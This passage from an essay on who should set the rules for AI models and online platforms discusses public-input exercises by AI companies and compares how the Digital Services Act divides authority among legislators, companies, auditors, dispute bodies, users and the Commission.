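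The requirement of broad support excluded some of the questions on which guidance would have been most useful. One proposal was that an AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. Another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both divided the groups, so neither made the list. A chatbot still has to deal with that conflict when someone asks about assisted dying, and the public had left it to the model. *Governing the Algorithmic City* similarly argues that when the company's own principles overlap or conflict and nobody has ranked them, the model does much of the interpreting and so exercises some of the power.

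Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the instructions for its public models. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge answers, compared their views with its Model Spec and made some changes where the two differed. In both cases the company decided which of the public's views to adopt, so these exercises are better described as advice than as authorisation. Such advice can still reveal things that a company's staff would have missed.

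### Dividing authority among several bodies

Since each candidate has a different weakness, it is natural to combine them. The Digital Services Act already does this to some extent.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What general duties platforms have | EU legislators |
| What the rules are and how the feed ranks posts | The company, which must disclose its main ranking criteria |
| Whether the service endangers elections or media pluralism | The company first, then an outside auditor whom it pays |
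| Whether to restore a post after a complaint | The company, then a certified dispute body (whose decisions are not binding) or a court |
| Whether to use a feed that doesn't rely on profiling | The user |
| Whether to impose a fine | The European Commission |

The main benefit is that no single body can tilt the referendum without another having a chance to notice. A company that buries one campaign has to explain itself to an auditor, and a commissioner who wants to bury it has to get past the company and the courts. This matters more where reasonable people disagree about the right balance, because nobody can check the result against a correct answer, but people can still check whether those who chose it had to justify it to someone they didn't control.

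The arrangement also creates new disputes about where each body's authority ends. Legislators might want to leave questions of fact to experts and questions of value to elected representatives or a panel. But people disagree about which questions are factual, as the argument over the word "systemic" showed, so whoever sorts the questions gains some of the power that the division was supposed to spread. The authorities may also give conflicting orders. Vought's memorandum lets American agencies ask vendors to disclose any changes they made to comply with the rules of another government, such as the EU, China or California. One government may therefore treat a change as ideological tampering when another requires it as protection against discrimination.

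Dividing authority therefore moves the problem to the people who decide how to divide it. That can still be progress, because they make a few general decisions in public, which citizens can follow and contest, instead of millions of particular ones in private. How much progress depends on who can change the arrangement. The European Commission would need the European Parliament and the member states' governments to change the law before it could abolish the certified dispute bodies. Meta, by contrast, can rewrite the rules its Oversight Board interprets whenever it likes and decide for itself whether to hold another community forum.
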